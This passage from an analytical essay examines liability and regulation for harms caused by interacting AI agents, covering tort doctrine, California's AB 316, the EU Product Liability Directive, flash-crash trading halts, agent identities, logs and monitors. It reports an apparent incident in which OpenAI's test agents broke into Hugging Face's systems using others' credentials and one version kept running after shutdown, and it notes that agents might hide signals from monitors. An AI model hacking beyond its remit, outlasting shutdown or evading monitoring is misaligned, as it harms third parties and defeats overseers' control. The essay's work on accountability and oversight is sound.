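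A gap in responsibility is often acceptable if it only means that nobody deserves blame, but usually not if nobody has to explain and correct the harm. If nobody deserves blame for losing a Mars rover, the space agency can bear the loss and build another. Blaming an innocent technician would be unjust and wouldn't recover the rover. But if nobody has to answer for the unequal approvals by the router and the two lenders, the rejected applicants will get no explanation and the lending will continue as before.

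Deflationists also have to deal with firms' incentives. If a firm is less responsible when it foresees less, it can protect itself by testing less, keeping fewer records and asking fewer questions about the other agents its own will interact with. The usual answer in law and ethics is that people can be to blame for ignorance they should have remedied. That answer works well when the firm could have run a test on its own agents, but less well when competitors hold the information, because the firm may have no right to demand it.

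## Liability for harm caused by interacting agents

A court can order a firm to compensate a victim without finding anyone morally to blame, but it still needs a legal ground for choosing that firm. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a chain of three companies where such a ground is hard to find. Company X's agent takes a customer's request and hands part of the job to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. The harm comes from the combination rather than from any one agent's output.

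### Three companies and a burst pipe

The following case is invented. A customer who will be away for January asks X's household agent to cut her energy bill. X's agent hires Y's agent, which turns the thermostat down to 5°C, just warm enough to protect the pipes. Y's agent calls Z's agent, which buys electricity when it is cheap and can switch the heating off for up to eight hours when it is expensive. This is safe in an ordinary home, because a house at 18°C stays well above freezing for eight hours without heating. Y's setting is also safe as long as the heating can come on. On a very cold night, Z's agent switches off the heating in a house that is already at 5°C, and the pipes freeze and burst, causing $60,000 of water damage.

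Each agent did what its maker designed it to do, and no person chose the combination. The customer's contract with X may settle whether X pays. X may be unable to pass the loss on, since one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The customer has no contract with Y or Z, so she would have to sue them in tort, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

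### What the customer must prove

In a negligence claim in California, she must prove that a company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company can't defend itself by showing that its agent worked as designed, because the design itself may be careless. But she has to show which design was careless, and that depends on the messages the agents exchanged. If Y's agent reported that the house was already at 5°C, Z should probably have built an agent that took this into account. If Y's agent reported nothing, Y looks more careless. If X's agent had a frost warning and didn't pass it on, X may be at fault.

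Srinivasan points out that most multi-agent systems do not record these handoffs. Suppose there is no record, and the other evidence shows that exactly one of the three companies was careless, with each equally likely to be responsible. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Each of the customer's claims has only a one-in-three chance of being true, so she loses all three even though one company was certainly at fault.

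Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could show that the shot wasn't his. That reasoning helps a claimant only if all the defendants were careless. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the same court required everyone who had treated an unconscious patient to explain how he was injured. The customer could argue that, like the patient, she could not see what the defendants' agents were doing. But the medical staff were treating one patient together, whereas X, Y and Z may never have heard of one another.

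Product liability would free her from proving carelessness, since a manufacturer is generally liable for harm caused by a defective product. However, American courts developed these rules for physical goods, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes, and may not treat an agent as a product. The rule on component parts is another obstacle. A company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable if someone else assembles it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in the assembly. Y and Z could both say that they supplied sound components. The customer would have to show that X was the assembler, even though X never specified which agents to use and its software connected them while running. She would have a reasonable argument, because X sold an agent that could hire others and could have limited which ones it hired. But a court might decide that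 Y assembled the heating service, or that no one did.

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a firm is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, however carefully it hired and trained them. Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, explains that this doesn't currently extend to AI agents because they are not legal persons with duties, so they cannot commit a wrong for the firm to be liable for. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to attribute an agent's conduct, and even a form of intent, to firms without making the agent a legal person. That could help after a break-in, but it wouldn't help this customer. If three human technicians had made the same adjustments in good faith, each knowing only about their own, their employers might owe her nothing either.

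Joint liability is more useful to the customer once she has a claim against somebody. If X and Y are both legally responsible for the flood, she can collect the full repair bill from either. In California this applies to economic losses, but each defendant pays only its own share of compensation for distress. Srinivasan worries that courts will have no evidence for dividing fault among the companies, but that is mainly a problem for the companies when they work out what they owe one another. Missing records weaken the customer's case earlier, when she has to show that a particular company is liable at all.

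### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). X, for example, cannot escape liability by proving that its agent chose Y's agent without human involvement.

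California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* does not bar other defences, so a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. X can argue that nobody could have foreseen the frozen pipes or, failing that, that Y should have foreseen them.

Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, since each developed or used one of the agents. More seriously, the companies can still blame one another even if they can no longer blame their agents, and the law has no rule for dividing the loss between them. AB 316 also doesn't improve the customer's one-in-three case.

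### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

A customer in the European Union may soon have a much better claim. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and imposes liability without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 (the EU corrected the text in May to make clear that this includes that day). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could matter for agents, which companies update often.

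A private person generally cannot sue a company under a directive alone, so national governments must first write the directive into their own laws. By Jones Day's count, only Hungary had done so in June, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland still had no published draft, though the government said it would meet the deadline. People in some countries may therefore get the new rights late.

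The customer still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it. In the burst pipe example, a company that sells an agent to control thermostats can expect customers to combine it with one that moves electricity use to cheaper hours. Y's agent might therefore be defective even though it works perfectly alone, and so might Z's.

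Under the directive, a manufacturer is also liable for a defective component, including a service connected to its product, if the manufacturer made, authorised or consented to the connection. X built its agent to hire other agents, so it arguably consented in advance to whatever the agent connected. If courts accept this, X is liable for a defect in Y's agent even though it did not choose that agent. If Y were sued as the component's maker, it could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the design of X's product.

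Once the customer shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if they are excessively difficult for the customer to prove, for example because of technical complexity, and she shows that they are likely. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

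These rules are less effective when nobody kept records, because a company can disclose only the evidence it has. The customer could use the missing handoff records to show that proving her case is excessively difficult, but she would still need to show that a defect is likely. She does not have to single out one careless company to do this, because all three products can be defective at once. If more than one company is liable, she can recover the whole loss from any one of those liable.

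A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so a company might argue that nobody could have predicted how a group of agents would behave. The company's own ignorance is not enough, because the test is what anyone could have discovered. The defence would probably fail for Y, since simulating both agents during a cold week would have revealed the danger. It is more plausible for a harm that appears only above some unknown number of agents, like the reversals in the naming game. Governments may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

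Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that are not used solely for work. It would not cover drivers who paid too much for petrol, applicants who were refused loans, or Hugging Face. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability law but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). These victims must rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

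Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting on such a proposal until January 2027 and expects to publish its final report late that year.

### The case for strict liability

Weil argues that American law should go further and make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. His argument has four premises:

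1. Carelessness is very hard to prove, because nobody has settled what reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model consists of, and the developer holds the evidence.
2. Developing such models remains dangerous even when developers take reasonable care.
3. Tort law already imposes strict liability on activities of this kind, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals.
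4. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way of reducing the risk, including during internal tests that most regulation doesn't reach.

The first premise is convincing in general, but the attack on Hugging Face is a weak example of the second. Weil wrote in July, when OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless. In August, OpenAI's report revealed that it had decided to continue the tests in June and resume them in July. If those decisions were careless, ordinary negligence law might be enough.

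The third premise is an analogy that fits some agents better than others. American courts usually reserve this form of strict liability for activities that are highly dangerous and not in common use. Testing a model's ability to break into computers might qualify, but running an agent that adjusts thermostats almost certainly would not. Such liability would therefore miss many emergent failures, because they can arise among agents that are harmless on their own.

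The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an opposing view by Maarten Herbosch, who thinks AI agents require targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul. However, he accepts that complex systems create distinctive problems, and groups of agents from several companies are a good example of such systems.

### Too much deterrence

A strictly liable developer might give up activities that do more good than harm. Suppose a security test is worth $2 million to the developer and $8 million to others whose software becomes safer, but carries an expected harm of $3 million to outsiders. The test would benefit society by $7 million on average. But the developer would expect to lose $1 million after paying for the harm, so it would cancel the test. Under negligence law, a careful developer would run it. A government could solve this by paying for tests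 that benefit the public, but it would have to work out which ones do.

Liability may also discourage firms from reporting problems. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports a warning from Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, that companies may hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to punishment. He is talking about regulation, but the concern also applies to strict liability, because a firm that admits its agents caused the damage has conceded most of the case against it. Mandatory reporting and heavier penalties for concealment would reduce this problem, though they can't make a firm report something it chose not to look for.

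### Defendants who cannot pay

Even strict liability deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a developer with assets of $1 billion creates a 1% risk of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk.

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, starting when they use a model internally or even earlier. Insurers might refuse to sell it, or sell too little. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, supplied by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered cover for AI errors since 2025, but it depends on a system performing worse than expected, so it might not pay when every agent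 worked as designed. In the burst-pipe case, the customer's home insurance may be more useful. Her insurer could pay for the repairs and take over her claim against the companies, unless her policy required her to keep an empty house warm.

Weil acknowledges that some risks are too large or too correlated to insure, and wants courts to address them by awarding punitive damages after smaller incidents, scaled to the uninsurable risk that the developer imposed. In the example above, the developer's expected loss is $90 million less than the expected harm. If the same conduct also had a 10% chance of causing a minor incident, a court would have to add $900 million to the damages for that incident to make up the difference. But the court could calculate this only if it knew that the risk of disaster was 1% and not 0.1%. The remedy therefore depends on the kind of prediction that strict liability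 was supposed to make unnecessary, and nobody can yet estimate such a risk reliably for groups of agents.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion of another possibility, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that law, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers. A similar pool for AI could pay victims without first dividing the blame among its members, but someone would have to decide which firms must join.

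### Which firm is strictly liable?

Bills in Rhode Island and New York, which Weil cites with approval, would make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human had done it. This strict liability would apply however careful the developer had been, unless a user or an intermediary that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent.

This rule works reasonably well when one agent breaks into a computer. It may never apply to the burst pipe, because no agent did anything that would clearly be wrong for a human. Even if it did apply, the three agents might run on models from three different developers, and a court would again have to decide which model's conduct mattered.

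Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that the company hosting a model and the user could be jointly and severally liable. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* favours holding service providers liable because they are often best placed to pay. Srinivasan lists three ways for legislators to treat a chain of companies:

| Rule | What the customer can collect | Who bears the loss if Z is bankrupt |
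|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | All $60,000 from any liable company | The other liable companies |
| Proportional fault | Each company's share | The customer, for Z's share |
| Presumption against the company whose agent coordinated the job | All $60,000 from X, unless X rebuts the presumption | X, if it cannot recover from Y |

The presumption is probably the best rule for this customer. She knows who X is, and X is well placed to restrict which agents its own may hire and to require those agents to keep records. Joint and several liability is fairer to X if Y or Z was clearly more careless, but under it the customer must first establish that each company she sues is liable. The presumption doesn't help where there is no coordinator, as with thousands of trading agents that respond only to prices.

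These rules also work only if there is a firm to sue. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them, as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves. In their scheme, the owner of a dangerous dog pays for the damage it does, but a wild fox has no owner. An openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed may be more like the fox, with no owner to hold liable.

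### Rogue agents or management decisions

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue that words like "rogue" make the attack on Hugging Face look like the independent act of a machine. On their account, people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, so investigators should begin with those decisions. Beginning with why the model behaved as it did, they warn, could help the company present the attack as unforeseeable.

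They support this with a 64-day sequence of failures, from the first warning on 26 May to 29 July. Some of the most damaging failures came after the attack. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July or stop training and inference until 25 July, and on 29 July it found one version still running. An investigator can ask who knew what on each of these dates, and who had the authority to act, without a theory of how the agents influenced one another.

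Others had made similar points within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the incident a foreseeable failure caused by the company's choices. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objecting that talk of rogue AI confuses autonomy with faulty reward functions.

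Nguyen and colleagues have the better argument about this incident, since one firm ran all the agents. But they separate management from model behaviour too sharply. Whether it was careless to resume the tests on 7 July depends partly on what OpenAI could have expected its agents to do next, and research on the agents' behaviour can help establish that.

Their approach is also less effective when several firms are involved. An investigator could ask why X let its agent hire strangers, or why Y never tested its agent alongside one like Z's. These are good questions, but the firms may have reasonable answers. If each firm took reasonable precautions, an inquiry into management decisions will find no fault, even though the customer's house was flooded.

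### The inquiries into OpenAI

Hugging Face has not tested any of these theories in court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether it had broken state consumer protection laws, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. He had already joined 14 other attorneys general in demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and halt its internal cybersecurity tests. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative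 Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, including those during testing. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and other developers, and a Senate subcommittee and Montana have also opened inquiries. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on its most advanced models without outside oversight. Delaware, which approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, opened the most recent investigation. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker,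 2026) reported its subpoena on 2 November.

A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, but doesn't mean the company has broken the law. However, these authorities can pursue OpenAI for its conduct without identifying a decisive agent. At the panel that Keith describes, former FTC official Aaron Rieke said of companies that use AI: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

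Criminal charges are less likely. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless. In civil cases, Calo expects foreseeability to become easier to prove, since the next company will not be able to point out, as OpenAI could, that nothing like this had happened before. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something.

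## Rules that do not depend on measuring collective behaviour

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Five weeks later, regulators approved new rules for halting trade, before anyone had established why the crash happened. Their decision is a useful test of the argument from unmeasurable interaction, according to which regulation is inadequate where nobody can test a group in advance.

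### The flash crash and the trading halts

Two American agencies investigated the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, described the crash to a Senate subcommittee two weeks afterwards in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. In five minutes the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by 573 points, or about 5.5%, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny before closing above $40 again.

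| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash |
| 18 May 2010 | Staff of both agencies publish preliminary findings, without a settled cause |
| 10 June 2010 | The SEC approves five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares |
| 10 September 2010 | The SEC extends the pauses to more shares and some funds |
| 1 October 2010 | The agencies release their final report, which focuses on one large sell order |
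| April 2015 | The CFTC announces charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London |
| January 2016 | Three academics dispute that Sarao caused the crash |
| November 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty and admits that he contributed to the conditions behind it |

In June, the SEC (2010) approved rules that pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes on every American exchange if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. Schapiro told the senators that her agency was working on these pauses "even as we work to understand the causes of the volatility". The SEC (2010) extended the rules in a second announcement in September, three weeks before the final report. In 2012 it approved a replacement that stops a share from trading outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012).

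*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) says that the final report "identifies what happened". The report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), describes an investment firm's program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures. Each minute, its target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. For example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves and the volume rose to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived.

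The sell order cannot be the whole explanation. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) had already noted that a trader, evidently the one who placed this order, had carried out trades of similar size before, as had others.

The CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of also contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders for the main stock-index future that afternoon, and he admitted in a settlement that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance. However, he had cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the trading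 in detail in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash (reported in Fortune, 2016). Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets had broken down.

Some of these accounts are compatible, because Sarao may have made the market more fragile without causing the crash. But regulators did not have to choose between them, because pausing trading on every exchange at once makes sense under any of them. A change in price triggers the pause, regardless of who caused it.

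The regulators did measure a result of collective behaviour, because a share price is produced by the actions of thousands of traders. The preliminary findings had also identified a temporary shortage of buyers, and a pause might give buyers time to return. But the cause was still unsettled, and the regulators had no way to predict how the trading programs would interact. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for rules that require a regulator to certify a group as safe, but not for rules that limit the damage once something visible goes wrong.

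### Halts and speed limits

Some evidence suggests that even a very short pause can help. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the crash, the exchange stopped trading in the stock-index future for five seconds, and the price then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, and there is no way to know whether the price would have recovered without the pause. But the large seller kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the recovery began before that selling ended, which fits CME's account.

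This pause did depend on a prediction, but only of the next step. Many investors had left orders to sell automatically if the price fell to a certain level. The exchange's software stops trading when the latest price would trigger a chain of these orders that pushes the price beyond a set range. The software can calculate this because the exchange holds the orders. An AI agent that decides to sell only when it sees the price falling leaves no order in advance, so the exchange would have to rely on the price alone.

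Where trading stops also matters. The Dow Jones index reached its lowest point at 2:47 p.m., after the pause in futures, and shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share. Some people suspected that this drove orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers. In June the SEC avoided the problem by making all the exchanges pause together, which it could do because it regulated the venues where American shares traded.

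Setting the threshold is the main difficulty. Older rules for halting the entire market were in force on 6 May, but a fall of 9.2% was too small to trigger them. A much lower threshold would stop trading on ordinary bad days. It could also speed up a fall, because an owner who sees a share down 8% and expects trading to stop at 10% has a reason to sell immediately. The exchanges also had to choose a threshold when they cancelled trades afterwards. They cancelled trades in 326 securities that were made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, so someone who had sold at a 59% discount got nothing back.

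The Bank of England is considering similar measures for AI, including circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI was faulty (Seers, 2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, Breeden (2026) discussed how autonomous agents are changing markets and payments. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden's view that the question now includes whether the financial system can "observe and contain" agents' behaviour.

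If such a switch stops everyone, a fall in price is enough to trigger it, and nobody has to decide whether AI is responsible. A switch that stops only AI agents requires exchanges to know which orders come from agents. It could also worsen a crash by removing the agents that are buying. The preliminary findings on the flash crash suggested that some automated traders had deepened the fall by withdrawing from the market.

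Speed limits can prevent a surge instead of interrupting one. If each of the 100,000 home batteries that start charging when electricity becomes cheap had to wait for a random time of up to an hour, demand would rise by about 8 megawatts a minute instead of 500 megawatts at once. The price could then rise gradually, and agents that had not yet started charging could respond by waiting. A grid operator could make this delay a condition of connecting a battery without knowing how any agent works. Some households would miss part of the cheap period, and a similar delay would do harm where speed matters, as with agents that block fraud.

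### Doubts about human approval

A more familiar safeguard is to have a person approve what an agent does. Breeden said that relying on this for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". For example, if a bank ran 500 agents that each took 20 actions an hour, and a person needed 30 seconds to judge each action, the bank would need 84 people doing nothing else. With fewer people or less time, approval would become a formality. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is human oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

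Hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem for groups, because someone who approves actions one at a time sees only one agent's part in the outcome. If all 100,000 householders had to approve their own battery's charging, each could sensibly say yes and the surge would still happen.

Human approval is still useful for rare actions that are hard to reverse, provided the agent asks someone entitled to decide. In the laboratory study, the agent Ash asked for approval before resetting its email account, but it asked the stranger who was pressuring it instead of its owner.

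A group of agents also needs a person who can stop all of them at once and who sees information about the whole group. OpenAI had no such person when the first warnings of the attack on Hugging Face came. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues make it a separate requirement that people stay competent to oversee agents. This is sensible because people who only approve routine actions will get little practice in handling a crisis.

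### Agent identities and interaction logs

To block some agents and admit others, a service has to tell them apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems for this and related purposes. It uses driver training as an analogy for efforts to make each agent behave well. Roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates, which are useful whatever a particular driver is like.

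Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to people by verifying the identity of a person or company and then attaching that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only to those with a right to know, for example in a legal case. Chan and colleagues also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, which could list the copy's tools and certificates.

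None of this requires predicting how agents will interact. A marketplace can require an ID for entry, and a regulator can require one for agents that make payments. The main objection is that an ID is of little use until many services recognise it. If one shop turns away anonymous agents and its competitors don't, it may lose customers. By contrast, a system for reversing an agent's mistakes is useful even to the first firm that adopts it, as Chan and colleagues point out.

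An ID can also mislead. Owners can remove identifying data from an agent's output, and a stolen credential points to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, so the account used for each action did not reliably show whose agent had acted.

Common standards were still missing in 2026. The American standards agency NIST had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see as part of a wider move towards traceable accountability. But in August, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing measures that other controls depend on.

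An ID is much more useful when services also log what agents do to one another. Sarao's main program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash but traded only 81 contracts. A record of completed trades would have left out nearly everything he did. Agents' logs should therefore include requests, offers and withdrawn actions as well as results. Firms should keep these logs for years, since the CFTC did not bring its case against Sarao until 2015.

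Logs also need a common format. In their preliminary findings on the flash crash, the agencies complained that data recording and collection were neither standardised nor fully automated, even in one of the world's most closely regulated markets. Companies whose agents deal with one another could at least agree to record the sender, recipient, time, content and authority for each request. In the burst-pipe example, five such entries might be enough to show whether Z's agent had been told that the house was already at 5°C.

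Records of this kind could make coordination visible, an aim that an article in *AI and Society* calls "coordination transparency". An explanation of why each agent acted as it did may leave out who influenced whom. A map of messages would show that a group had formed, which agents directed it and how quickly others joined. If agents are supposed to be isolated, the rule could simply treat any message between them as a breach, so the firm wouldn't need to know whether they were planning an attack or sharing a harmless file.

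Most agents are allowed to communicate, however, so visible coordination may be good or bad. Some coordination leaves no messages to record, as when two pricing agents follow each other's public prices. Reid and colleagues warn that agents might also evade monitoring by hiding signals in ordinary-looking text. Competitors could misuse the logs too, since a retailer that sees exactly how a rival's agent responds can use this to keep prices high. Companies should therefore give sensitive logs to a regulator or an independent body, not to one another.

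### Monitoring one stated limit

Regulators can also state a result that a group of agents must not produce and check for it while the agents are running. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose such a system for finance. Software allows or refuses every important action, a monitor calculates a chosen figure for the whole group, and the system reduces the agents' authority when the figure crosses a limit. In the example of the two lenders and the router, the figure could be the difference in approval rates between the two groups of applicants.

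They say this arrangement requires a limit that can be expressed as a number and controls that no important action can bypass. The monitor must be accurate and fast enough to allow action before serious harm occurs, and the system must be able to restrict the agents in time. If these conditions don't hold, or if the restrictions themselves cause unacceptable harm to customers, they say firms should narrow the arrangement or reject it for that use.

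Accuracy and speed can conflict. If roughly half the applicants in each group get a loan, and n people apply from each group, the approval gap can easily vary by chance by up to about:

margin = 2 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

With 100 applicants from each group, the margin is 14 percentage points. A gap of 36 points, as in the earlier example, would be obvious, but a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. The monitor would need about 800 applicants from each group to detect the smaller gap with reasonable confidence. If 100 from each group applied every week, this would take two months, and the lenders would be treating people unequally the whole time. Two months may be tolerable for loans but is too long for a power grid, where the batteries could overload a substation in minutes.

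De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest a more general warning signal, which compares how the group behaves with how its operators expect it to behave:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. M₂ is 1 when the group behaves exactly as expected and 0 when the observed and expected behaviour don't overlap. Suppose the operators expect the group to approve 60% of applications and it approves only 40%. M₂ is then about 0.97, which looks reassuring even though the group approved a third fewer applications than expected. Operators would have to work out which values are worrying for each use.

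In a simulation, M₂ gave an earlier warning than a monitor that waited for a prohibited outcome, although the researchers had constructed the pattern of change for the demonstration. M₂ also depends on a model of normal behaviour, so part of the prediction problem remains. A fixed limit on the approval gap needs no such model, because law or policy sets it.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that it covers only the harm somebody thought to state. The lenders could also close the gap by rejecting more people from the favoured group until both groups had an approval rate of 32%, which would help nobody. And operators cannot tell from a breach alone which agent to restrict, so they may have to restrict all of them, including some that would have caused no harm, while they look for a better solution. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list such unnecessary restrictions among the drawbacks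 that firms need to measure. They have not yet tested the arrangement outside simulations.

### Incident reports and independent investigations

METR, which examined how OpenAI's agents behaved in July, called in 2026 for mandatory incident reporting and independent investigation. A duty to report can apply when a firm's agents took part in a serious event, without proof that they caused it. This would avoid the uncertainty about causation in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. Chan and colleagues would let agents file reports too, for example when another agent sends them a suspicious request. Such reports could reveal a problem early, but malfunctioning or malicious agents could flood the system with false ones, so each report would need a verified sender.

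An investigator with public authority can gather evidence from many firms quickly. After the flash crash, the SEC and CFTC obtained data from exchanges and traders across the market, including more than 17 million share trades in a single hour, and published preliminary findings after 12 days. The outside investigators in the Hugging Face case worked on OpenAI's terms, and if several firms had been involved, they would have needed consent from each one. A public investigator with the power to demand logs would not need that consent.

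Such an investigation might still not settle the cause. CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates an advisory committee's recommendations to February 2011, about nine months after the crash, but Sarao's role became public only in 2015. Even so, the first inquiry identified weaknesses that regulators could correct, and that were worth correcting whoever had started the fall. For example, some trading firms met their duty to offer a price by offering to buy shares for a penny, never expecting anyone to accept. During the crash, automated sellers accepted these offers.

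Investigators arrive after the harm, and their work prevents later failures only if those failures resemble the first one and somebody acts on the findings. Protecting honest reports of near misses, as aviation does, could make firms less afraid to report them, but legislators would have to make sure that the law did not protect firms that ignored the warnings they reported.

### Who can apply each measure

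All of these measures become harder to apply as agents move beyond a single organisation.

| Measure | Singular setting | Federated setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts and speed limits | The firm can stop or slow its own agents | The operator can stop everyone on its platform | Only services that the agents pass through can act |
| Identities and logs | The firm can require both | The operator can make them a condition of entry | They help only if many services ask for them |
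| One stated limit | The firm has the data | An operator or regulator must combine several firms' data | Nobody can observe the whole group |
| Reports and investigations | An investigator needs access to one firm | An investigator needs power over several firms | Victims can report, but the owners may be unknown |

A firm that has the power to act may not use it well. OpenAI governed every agent in the attack, but it was slow to shut down its research models afterwards. A firm should therefore practise stopping its agents before it needs to, and a regulator could ask for a demonstration. This would test in advance whether the firm can stop its agents, not how they behave together.

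The federated setting may offer the best opportunities for new rules. The operator of a marketplace can see all the prices, refuse agents without an ID and suspend trading, and the retailers have already accepted its terms. But operators' interests may differ from the public's. If the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when the pricing agents keep prices high, so it has little reason to set a limit on prices or report that the agents have passed one. A regulator would have to impose those duties on the operator.

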